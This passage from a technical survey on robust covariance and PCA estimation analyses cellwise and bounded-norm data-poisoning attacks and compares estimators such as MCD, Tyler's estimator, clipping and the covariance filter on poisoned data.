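Part of the argument carries over, because the Efron–Stein inequality holds for any estimator. The sample covariance of Gaussian data with covariance I has a variance of p(p + 1)/n in squared Frobenius norm. Any estimator that returns the sample covariance on clean data, as that of Duchi and colleagues does, therefore has a shift of at least √(2εp(p + 1)/n), which is 0.14 at p = 100, n = 10,000 and 1% poison. Extending the whole argument would also require showing that every rate-optimal covariance estimator varies this much and must follow small changes in the true covariance even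 when ε is below 1/√n.

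## Poisoning single entries or every row slightly

Guarantees that assume a limit on the number of poisoned rows apply only if most rows are clean. An adversary can leave no row clean by altering a small fraction of the entries, scattered over the table, or by moving every row a little.

### Altering single entries

If each row has 100 measurements, an adversary can corrupt every row by changing only 1% of the table, one entry per row. Random errors do similar damage. If each entry is independently wrong with probability 5%, *Cellwise Outliers* calculates that 51% of rows contain an error when each row has 14 measurements, and 97% when each has 70.

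The cellwise breakdown point is the smallest m/n at which an adversary who can replace up to m entries in each column, in any rows, can make the estimate useless. Replacing m whole rows changes only m entries per column, so an estimator's cellwise breakdown point is never higher than its row-wise one.

An estimator that tolerates many corrupted rows can break when a far smaller fraction of the table's entries is corrupted. With n = 1,000 rows, p = 100 columns and a subset size of h = 750, the MCD withstands 250 replaced rows, but 251 huge entries in different rows are enough to break it. Spread evenly over the columns, that is at most three entries per column, or about 0.25% of the table. Spherical PCA also fails if the adversary makes one entry in each row huge and spreads these entries evenly over the columns. Every row then points along a measurement axis, and the spatial sign covariance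 becomes I/p, whatever the clean data were.

No affine-equivariant estimator of covariance can do much better. Its cellwise breakdown point is at most

$$\frac{1}{n}\left\lceil\frac{n-1}{p}\right\rceil\approx\frac1p,$$

compared with almost one half when the adversary replaces whole rows. To reach this limit, the adversary picks a hyperplane through one clean point, tilted so that it is not parallel to any measurement axis. Every other point can reach the hyperplane by a change in just one of its entries, and any entry will do. The adversary can therefore share the changes equally among the columns.

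If all the data lie in a hyperplane, an affine equivariant covariance estimate must be singular. Stretching space by a factor of 2 perpendicular to the hyperplane moves none of the points, so the estimate must stay the same. But equivariance also requires the estimated variance in that direction to quadruple, so it must be zero. With 10,000 rows and 100 columns, an adversary can move all the data into a hyperplane by changing one entry per row, or 100 per column. An adversary who can only replace whole rows would have to replace 9,900 of them to make the ordinary covariance singular.

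The altered entries need not look unusual. Suppose each row contains 100 measurements that each have variance 1 but nearly cancel, so their sum also has variance 1. The adversary can make every row sum to exactly zero by changing one entry per row, typically by about one standard deviation. Any affine-equivariant estimate then gives the sum zero variance, and a detector based on it would place ordinary new rows infinitely far from the centre.

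The same ceiling applies to PCA methods whose estimated subspace rotates with the data, such as ordinary, winsorized and spherical PCA. The adversary moves the data onto a hyperplane perpendicular to one direction of the clean principal subspace, so the estimate lies inside the hyperplane and excludes that direction.

A higher cellwise breakdown point therefore requires an estimator that works with the columns as they were recorded. The cellwise MCD chooses a set of trusted entries, a centre and a covariance to make the trusted entries as likely as possible under a Gaussian model, and treats all other entries as missing. A penalty on each distrusted entry keeps it from discarding too many, and each column must keep at least h entries, by default three quarters of the column. A fixed lower limit on the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance prevents implosion. Depending on h, the cellwise breakdown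 point can reach about one half, but most estimators of this kind are practical only up to about 20 columns.

### Covariances built pair by pair

A cheaper approach estimates each entry of the covariance matrix from only two columns. Loh and Tan (2015), in *High-dimensional robust precision matrix estimation*, analyse the estimate

$$\hat\Sigma_{jk}=\hat\sigma_j\,\hat\sigma_k\,\sin\!\Big(\frac{\pi}{2}\tau_{jk}\Big).$$

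Each σ̂ is the rescaled median absolute deviation of a column. The rank correlation τ, known as Kendall's tau, is an average over all pairs of rows, where a pair counts +1 if the two measurements differ in the same direction from one row to the other and −1 if they differ in opposite directions. For Gaussian data, the sine converts τ into the ordinary correlation. Loh and Tan also study a version based on Spearman's rank correlation.

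Altering a fraction ε of the entries in each column affects at most 2εn rows of any two columns, and therefore at most a fraction 4ε of the pairs of rows. Each pair's contribution to Kendall's τ changes by at most 2, so τ shifts by at most 8ε and the estimated correlation by at most 4πε, which is 0.13 at ε = 1%. This bound is Lipschitz in the fraction of altered entries and holds for any clean data set. A similar bound for the scales does require a condition on the clean data, because the scales are estimated with medians.

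Loh and Tan bound the error instead. They assume Gaussian clean data and an adversary who alters entries at random places, without seeing the data. If no standard deviation exceeds M, then with high probability no entry of the estimate is off by more than

$$C\sqrt{\frac{\log p}{n}}+(97M^2+89M+82)\,\varepsilon .$$

The first term matches the best possible rate for clean data, and the second is proportional to the amount of poison. The constants are too large for practical use. With M = 1 and ε = 1%, the second term is 2.7, even though no clean variance exceeds 1. The theorem also doesn't apply when ε is above about 1.2%.

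The median absolute deviations stay bounded until the adversary alters half of a column, and no correlation can exceed 1, so the matrix also stays bounded until then. Loh and Tan estimate the inverse covariance from this matrix with the graphical lasso, which favours inverses with many zeros, and prove that the estimate has a cellwise breakdown point of 50%. The graphical lasso's penalty on off-diagonal entries keeps the inverse finite even if the covariance estimate is singular.

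CLIME, another method for estimating sparse inverses, has a similar error rate, but Loh and Tan construct a two-column data set on which CLIME has no solution after one entry in each column is changed. Gnanadesikan and Kettenring's older pairwise method estimates each covariance from the spreads of the sum and the difference of two columns. Its breakdown point is at most 25%, because an altered entry in either column corrupts the sum.

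Pairwise estimates lose affine equivariance, and they may also be incompatible with one another because each correlation is estimated separately. For example, if one measurement has correlation 0.9 with each of two others, those two must have a correlation of at least 0.62. An estimate of 0.5 would imply a negative variance for some linear combination of the three. Loh and Tan therefore replace the matrix with the closest valid one, measured by the largest difference in any entry. This at most doubles the largest error.

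They also lose accuracy in directions that combine many measurements. Suppose there are 100 independent measurements with variance 1, and an adversary replaces 1% of the rows, half with large positive numbers in every column and half with large negative ones. Every τ rises from 0 to about 0.02 and every estimated correlation to about 0.03. These errors are small for each entry, but they add up along the direction that weights all measurements equally, where the estimated variance rises from 1 to about 4.2. With 1,000 measurements, it rises to about 33. Matrix depth, whose guarantee covers all directions at once, limits the rise to 4.8% in large samples when 1% of rows are poisoned, but it does not protect against scattered poisoned entries.

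### A limit on the total change

The attacker in the ANTIDOTE study changed many rows by moderate amounts. Li, Lai and Cui (2019), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Subspace Learning*, find the worst such attack on ordinary PCA. The adversary sees the whole centred data matrix and may add any matrix with Frobenius norm at most η, so the points move a root-mean-square distance of at most b = η/√n. The goal is to maximise θ, the largest principal angle between the clean and poisoned principal subspaces.

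If PCA keeps d components, the answer depends only on the singular values s_d and s_{d+1} of the data matrix, where s_j = √(nλ_j) and λ_j is the jth largest eigenvalue of the covariance. The optimal change has at most four nonzero entries in the basis of the clean principal components, all involving only the last component kept and the first one dropped.

If η is at least (s_d − s_{d+1})/√2, the adversary can turn the subspace by 90°. It spends half of the squared budget on lowering s_d and half on raising s_{d+1} until they are equal, after which the dropped component can take the other's place. Below that budget, the formulas of Li and colleagues simplify to

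$$\sin 2\theta=\frac{2\eta\sqrt{s_d^2+s_{d+1}^2-\eta^2}}{s_d^2-s_{d+1}^2}.$$

In the running example the right-hand side is 2b√(5 − b²)/3, whatever the number of points.

| Root-mean-square move per point, b | Largest rotation |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.3° |
| 0.2 | 8.6° |
| 0.5 | 23° |
| 0.7 | 41° |
| 0.71 or more | 90° |

For a small budget b, the rotation is proportional to b, with a constant that depends on the eigenvalue gap, as in the Davis–Kahan bound. At the threshold, the adversary multiplies every first coordinate by 0.75 and every second coordinate by 1.5, which makes both standard deviations 1.5.

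Robust estimators cannot repair this damage. The optimal attack applies the same linear map to every point, so Gaussian data remain Gaussian. At the threshold, the poisoned data are a sample from a Gaussian with variance 2.25 in every direction. An adversary with the same budget could have produced this sample from clean data whose first component was the second axis, so no method can tell which axis was the original first component.

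Changing only one row uses more of this budget than the optimal attack does. To flip the first component of 1,000 points, a single point must lie about 55 from the centre, while the optimal attack needs a total η of 22.4. Li and colleagues also solve the case where the added matrix has rank one, so that all points move along a single line. A 90° turn then takes a budget of s_d − s_{d+1}, which is √2 times what the unrestricted attack needs.

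They tested both attacks on 60 gasoline samples, predicting each sample's octane rating from its spectrum at 401 wavelengths by regression on four principal components. Predictions worsened as the attack budget grew. Under the unrestricted attack, accuracy dropped sharply once η reached (s₄ − s₅)/√2, as the theory predicts. They did not test any defences.

### A limit on every entry

Limiting how much each entry can change models rounding errors as well as attacks, since storing data in 8 bits changes every number slightly. If each of a point's p entries may change by up to δ, the point can move a Euclidean distance of up to δ√p, which is large when p is large.

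Suppose each row contains 10,000 independent measurements, the first with variance 4 and the others with variance 1, and δ = 0.01. The adversary adds 0.01 to each of the other 9,999 entries if the first measurement is positive and subtracts 0.01 if it is negative. No entry moves by more than 1% of its standard deviation, but the changes create a strong correlation between the first measurement and the sum of the others. This correlation turns the first principal component by 29°, even with unlimited data.

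How much of this damage is avoidable depends on the principal subspace. Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations*, measure its exposure by

$$\kappa=\max_{|y_j|\le1\ \text{for all } j}\ \|\Pi y\|,$$

where Π projects a point onto the subspace. Changes of up to δ per entry can move a point's projection by κδ and no farther. For a single component, κ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. It is 1 if the component involves one measurement and 10 if it weights 100 measurements equally. In general κ lies between 1 and √p.

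Awasthi, Chen and Vijayaraghavan (2020), in *Estimating Principal Components under Adversarial Perturbations*, give an efficient algorithm for Gaussian data that searches for a subspace with small κ. Provided κδ is small enough relative to the eigenvalue gap, the squared Frobenius distance between the estimated and the true projection is, for large samples, at most of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{d\,\lambda_1}\;\kappa\,\delta}{\lambda_d-\lambda_{d+1}} .$$

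In the example with 10,000 measurements, κ is 1 and the bound, ignoring constants, is 0.0067, which corresponds to an angle of about 3°. The sample size must grow as κ⁴, whereas a method with unlimited computing time needs only κ². If finding hidden cliques in random graphs is as hard as commonly conjectured, no efficient algorithm can close this gap.

The bound limits the squared distance, so the angle it allows shrinks only as √δ, and the bound is not Lipschitz in δ. Much of this loss is unavoidable when κ is at least 2d and δ lies between √(dλ₁)·κ/p and √(dλ₁)/κ. In that range, the adversary can make the data look like a sample from a Gaussian whose principal subspace differs from the true one by as much as the bound allows, up to logarithmic factors. This holds for every covariance. For smaller δ, ordinary PCA does better, because its rotation is at most proportional to δ√p.

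The gain over ordinary PCA is large only if κ is well below √p. The 2019 paper measured κ on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, after a cosine transform of each colour channel's 1,024 pixel values. For each channel, a 200-dimensional subspace captured more than 99% of the signal and had a κ between 19 and 21, compared with the maximum of √p = 32. Lowering κ from 32 to 20 reduces the 2020 bound on the angle by only about a fifth.

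## The estimators compared on the same poisoned data

The bounds for the estimators come from different proofs, and their constants are usually too loose to rank the estimators on a given data set. Running several estimators on the same poisoned data does rank them, but only for the poison the experimenter chose.

### The filter and its early competitors

*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* presents its experiments as the first known tests of robust estimators in high dimensions. Its filter often removed no points when run with the constants from the proof, so the paper adds a search that adjusts the cutoff until the filter discards between half and one and a half times the poisoned fraction ε. The analyst therefore has to know ε at least roughly.

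Their covariance test used Gaussian data in p = 10 to 100 dimensions, with 5% poison and 200 points per dimension. At p = 100 that is 20,000 points, while the theory requires on the order of p²/ε², or four million. They compared the filter with the ordinary covariance, a rule that prunes distant points, a search for the minimum volume ellipsoid using random subsets, and the dimension-halving method of Lai and colleagues. They measured each estimate's relative Frobenius error and subtracted the error of the sample covariance of the clean points, which is about 0.73 at p = 100. The filter's excess error was about 0.0001 in high dimensions. The method of Lai and colleagues had an excess between 0.1 and 2, and the other three did much worse.

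The team used two patterns of poison. In the first, the clean covariance was the identity and every poisoned point sat at the origin. This lowers each variance by 5%, and in 100 dimensions these errors add up to 0.5 in Frobenius norm. The test did not include spherical PCA or Tyler's estimator, but this poison would not have changed the directions they estimate, because both use only each point's direction from the centre and a point at the centre has no direction.

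In the second pattern, the clean data had one large variance (11 according to the paper's main text, 101 according to its appendix), and the poison varied widely along a random direction. The team wanted noise that no simple pruning rule could catch. At p = 100, however, about four fifths of the poisoned points lie more than 20 from the centre, compared with at most about 8% of the clean points, and a careful adversary would have kept the poison closer in.

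The same paper includes a test on the genetic records of about 1,400 Europeans. In the original study, the first two principal components of these records reproduced a rough map of Europe. The team took a 20-dimensional version of the data, rotated it at random and added points whose coordinates took only a few values. They then compared the filter with pruning, random subsets, the method of Lai and colleagues and three algorithms for another form of robust PCA. Only the filter and the method of Lai and colleagues recovered the map. The team thought the filter stretched the map less, but they admitted this was hard to judge and gave no numerical error. The filter also removed some of the real records, particularly those of people from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the data were from Turkey, so a filter could easily mistake them for outliers.

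The paper reports no running times, but the fourth-moment matrices used up the memory on the team's machines, which limited the covariance test to 100 dimensions.

### Clustered poison and Tyler's estimator

Nikai and colleagues tested their shrinkage of the inverse scatter matrix against four other estimators in January 2026. Each data set had 100 points in 2 to 55 dimensions, and three of the points were outliers. The outliers lay either in three random directions (scattered) or close together in one direction (clustered). The table gives the root-mean-square error in Frobenius norm over 1,000 trials, for a clean covariance with trace p whose largest eigenvalue is 60% of the trace. The older shrinkage method in the table shrinks Tyler's estimate itself, not its inverse, towards the identity. The last row gives the error from ignoring the data and returning the identity.

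| Estimator | Scattered, p = 55 | Clustered, p = 25 | Clustered, p = 35 | Clustered, p = 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample covariance | 20.3 | 15.0 | 21.1 | 33.2 |
| Tyler | 5.0 | 2.8 | 20.2 | 47.0 |
| Tyler, older shrinkage | 4.9 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 38.8 |
| Tyler, shrinkage of the inverse | 6.4 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 7.7 |
| Spatial sign covariance | 11.5 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| Identity | 32.5 | 14.4 | 20.4 | 32.5 |

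With 3% poison, Tyler's estimator collapsed between 25 and 35 dimensions, as expected from its breakdown point of 1/p, which is 3% at dimension p = 33. With 10% poison, it collapsed at about p = 10. Beyond the threshold, some clean points had larger Mahalanobis distances under Tyler's estimate than the outliers did, so using these distances to find and remove the poison would have deleted clean data.

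Other estimators did better than the new one in some settings. When the outliers were scattered, the new estimator's error at p = 55 was 27% higher than that of Tyler's estimator. When the clean covariance was the identity and the outliers formed a cluster, the spatial sign covariance did best at p = 55, with an error of 5.6 against 6.5. The spatial sign covariance compresses the eigenvalues, which does no harm when the true eigenvalues are all equal.

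Nikai and colleagues also ran both methods over the whole range of shrinkage coefficients. On clustered poison, the older shrinkage method came close to the new one when its coefficient was well chosen, so its failure in the table seems to come from the formula that sets the coefficient from the data.

It is unclear how far out the outliers lie. The paper puts their squared Mahalanobis distance at ten times the clean average, but the errors of the sample covariance fit an unsquared distance ten times the typical one, which makes the square a hundred times as large. This affects only the first row, because the other estimators use only the directions of the points. The collapse also occurred when the multiple was one, so that the outliers lay no farther out than ordinary points.

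### Clipping, the MCD and Huber-type methods

*Cross-Fitted Clipped Covariance Estimation with a Data-Driven Tail-Energy Criterion* (He and Yan, 2026) compares clipping with the MCD and several newer methods. The paper's own method is winsorizing, using the candidate radius that minimizes the sum of the estimated sampling error and the estimated variance lost by clipping.

Each data set has 400 points in 200 dimensions. Five directions have variance 11 and the other 195 have variance 1. The clean data follow a lognormal distribution, which is skewed and has heavy tails. In the poisoned data, 5% of the points are replaced by Gaussian points with covariance cΣ, where Σ is the clean covariance. The table gives each estimator's error in operator norm, divided by ‖Σ‖, and its average running time on clean data.

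| Estimator | No poison | c = 25 | c = 400 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample covariance | 0.60 | 3.5 | 56 | 0.0004 |
| Sample covariance shrunk towards the identity | 0.50 | 3.1 | 54 | 0.008 |
| MCD | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Clipping, radius chosen from the data | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Clipping, radius set from the true distribution | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.0007 |
| Matrix Huber method, true scale supplied | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 2.7 |
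| Huber's method entry by entry | 0.32 | 2.1 | 30 | 418 |

The last row averages three trials because each fit took about seven minutes, while the other rows average 100. Two methods received information about the clean distribution that no analyst would have. When the matrix Huber method selected its own scale from three candidates, its error rose to about 0.52 at every level of poisoning.

Even without poison, the ranking of the estimators depends on the tails of the data. On clean Gaussian data, the sample covariance had an error of 0.35 and the MCD 0.41, but on clean lognormal data the MCD had the smaller error. Huber's method applied to each entry had the smallest error on both kinds of clean data, but it was among the worst once the poison was far from the clean data.

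This test is mild in two respects. First, the poison has the same shape as the clean data. The expected sample covariance is (0.95 + 0.05c)Σ, which has the same eigenvectors as Σ, so with enough data even ordinary PCA would find the right components. Second, the outliers are easy to spot. At c = 25 they are typically about five times as long as the clean points, so clipping removes most of their influence.

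An adversary who targeted the clipped estimate would do far more damage. Suppose the clean data are Gaussian with the same covariance, so a typical point has a squared length of 250. He and Yan's rule never clips more than about 30% of the points, so the radius is at least the length of a typical point. If the adversary places 5% of the data at that length along a minor axis, this adds 12.5 to a variance of 1. The relative error is then about 1.1, nearly three times the largest in the table for this method, and the false component outranks all five real ones. The MCD, whose error hardly changed in the test, is also vulnerable to poison on a line. By the earlier calculation, 5% of such poison can inflate one of its variances 16-fold in only 20 dimensions.

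### Letting the data choose the MCD's subset

Any comparison that includes the MCD must also set its subset size h. *Data-Adaptive Subset-Size Selection for Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimation* (Li and Jin, 2026) compares the two usual choices, slightly more than half and three quarters of the data, with a size determined by the data. The rule increases h one point at a time and records the distance from the subset's centre to the nearest point outside the subset. This distance tends to be large when the subset contains all the regular points but none of a separate group of outliers. Once the subset starts to include those outliers, the covariance changes and the distance falls. The rule stops at the first clear peak in this distance.

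They report gains over both fixed sizes in simulations, mainly in estimating scatter. In their real examples, the choice of h matters even after reweighting. For six measurements on 100 counterfeit Swiss banknotes, the reweighted estimate kept 79 notes when h was 53 and 82 when h was 75. The adaptive rule chose h = 85 and kept 85 notes. These counts do not measure accuracy, because nobody knows which notes are true outliers.

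For satellite radar data on 1,573 pixels in three frequency bands, the rule chose h = 1,569. That subset contained four of the eight outliers listed in the data's documentation, although reweighting then excluded all eight. An adversary could break an MCD with h fixed at 1,569 by replacing five pixels, or 0.3% of the data, so the protection depends on the rule choosing a smaller h when poison is present. Li and Jin's theory covers a small amount of poison concentrated at a single point. If an adversary spread the poison so that there was no gap between it and the clean data, there might be no peak for the rule to detect.

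### One pattern for all, or an attack on each

None of these studies runs the filter, the MCD, Tyler's estimator and the spatial signs side by side. He and Yan leave out Tyler's estimator and filtering, Nikai and colleagues leave out the MCD and filtering, and the 2017 paper includes the filter but none of the other three. Their numbers cannot be merged into one ranking, because the data, the poison and the error measures differ.

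The studies also share the weakness of applying the same poisoning patterns to every estimator. The 2017 team tried several kinds of noise and reported some that gave the tested methods the most trouble, but they did not search for the worst placement against each method. The clusters used by Nikai and colleagues happen to be close to the worst case for Tyler's estimator, because poison on one line breaks it. They are not the worst case for the spatial signs, which are damaged more by poison along a low-variance direction than along a random one.

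The running example shows how much the choice of pattern matters. The next table gives the rotation of the first principal component in large samples when 5% poison is mixed in as symmetric pairs of points. The MCD uses half the data, without reweighting.

| Placement of the poison | Ordinary PCA | Spherical PCA | Tyler | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance 20, on the second axis | 90° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
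| Distance 20, at 50° to the first axis | 46° | 4.5° | 3.2° | 0° |
| Distance 1.45, on the second axis | 0° | 0° | 0° | 90° |

An experimenter who tried only the first two patterns would rank the MCD first. On the third pattern, which was designed against the MCD, it ranks last, while the other estimators return the correct axis. Reweighting would fix this failure, but an adversary who expected reweighting would place the poisoned points differently.

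The covariance filter passes all three tests if its cutoff is low enough to remove the distant points. It is vulnerable to poison that raises the fourth moments slightly too little to trigger it. If the constant K in its stopping rule is 1, the adversary can centre the poison near (3.8, 2.7) and (−3.8, −2.7) and give it the same spread as the clean data in the remaining direction. The filter then stops immediately and returns a first component that is 7.7° off. The same amount of poison can rotate Tyler's estimate by at most 4.0°.

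The experimenters also generated the artificial poison in the simulations without looking at the clean sample, so these tests cover Huber contamination but not the stronger replacement adversary.

A fairer test would search for a separate attack on each estimator. The experimenter could run each estimator over a grid of attacks that vary the poison's direction, distance and spread and the rule for deleting clean points. The largest shift found is a lower bound on the shift an adversary can cause, since a better attack may lie outside the grid. A proof gives an upper bound. For the breakdown point of spherical PCA in the running example, the bounds from attack and proof are close.
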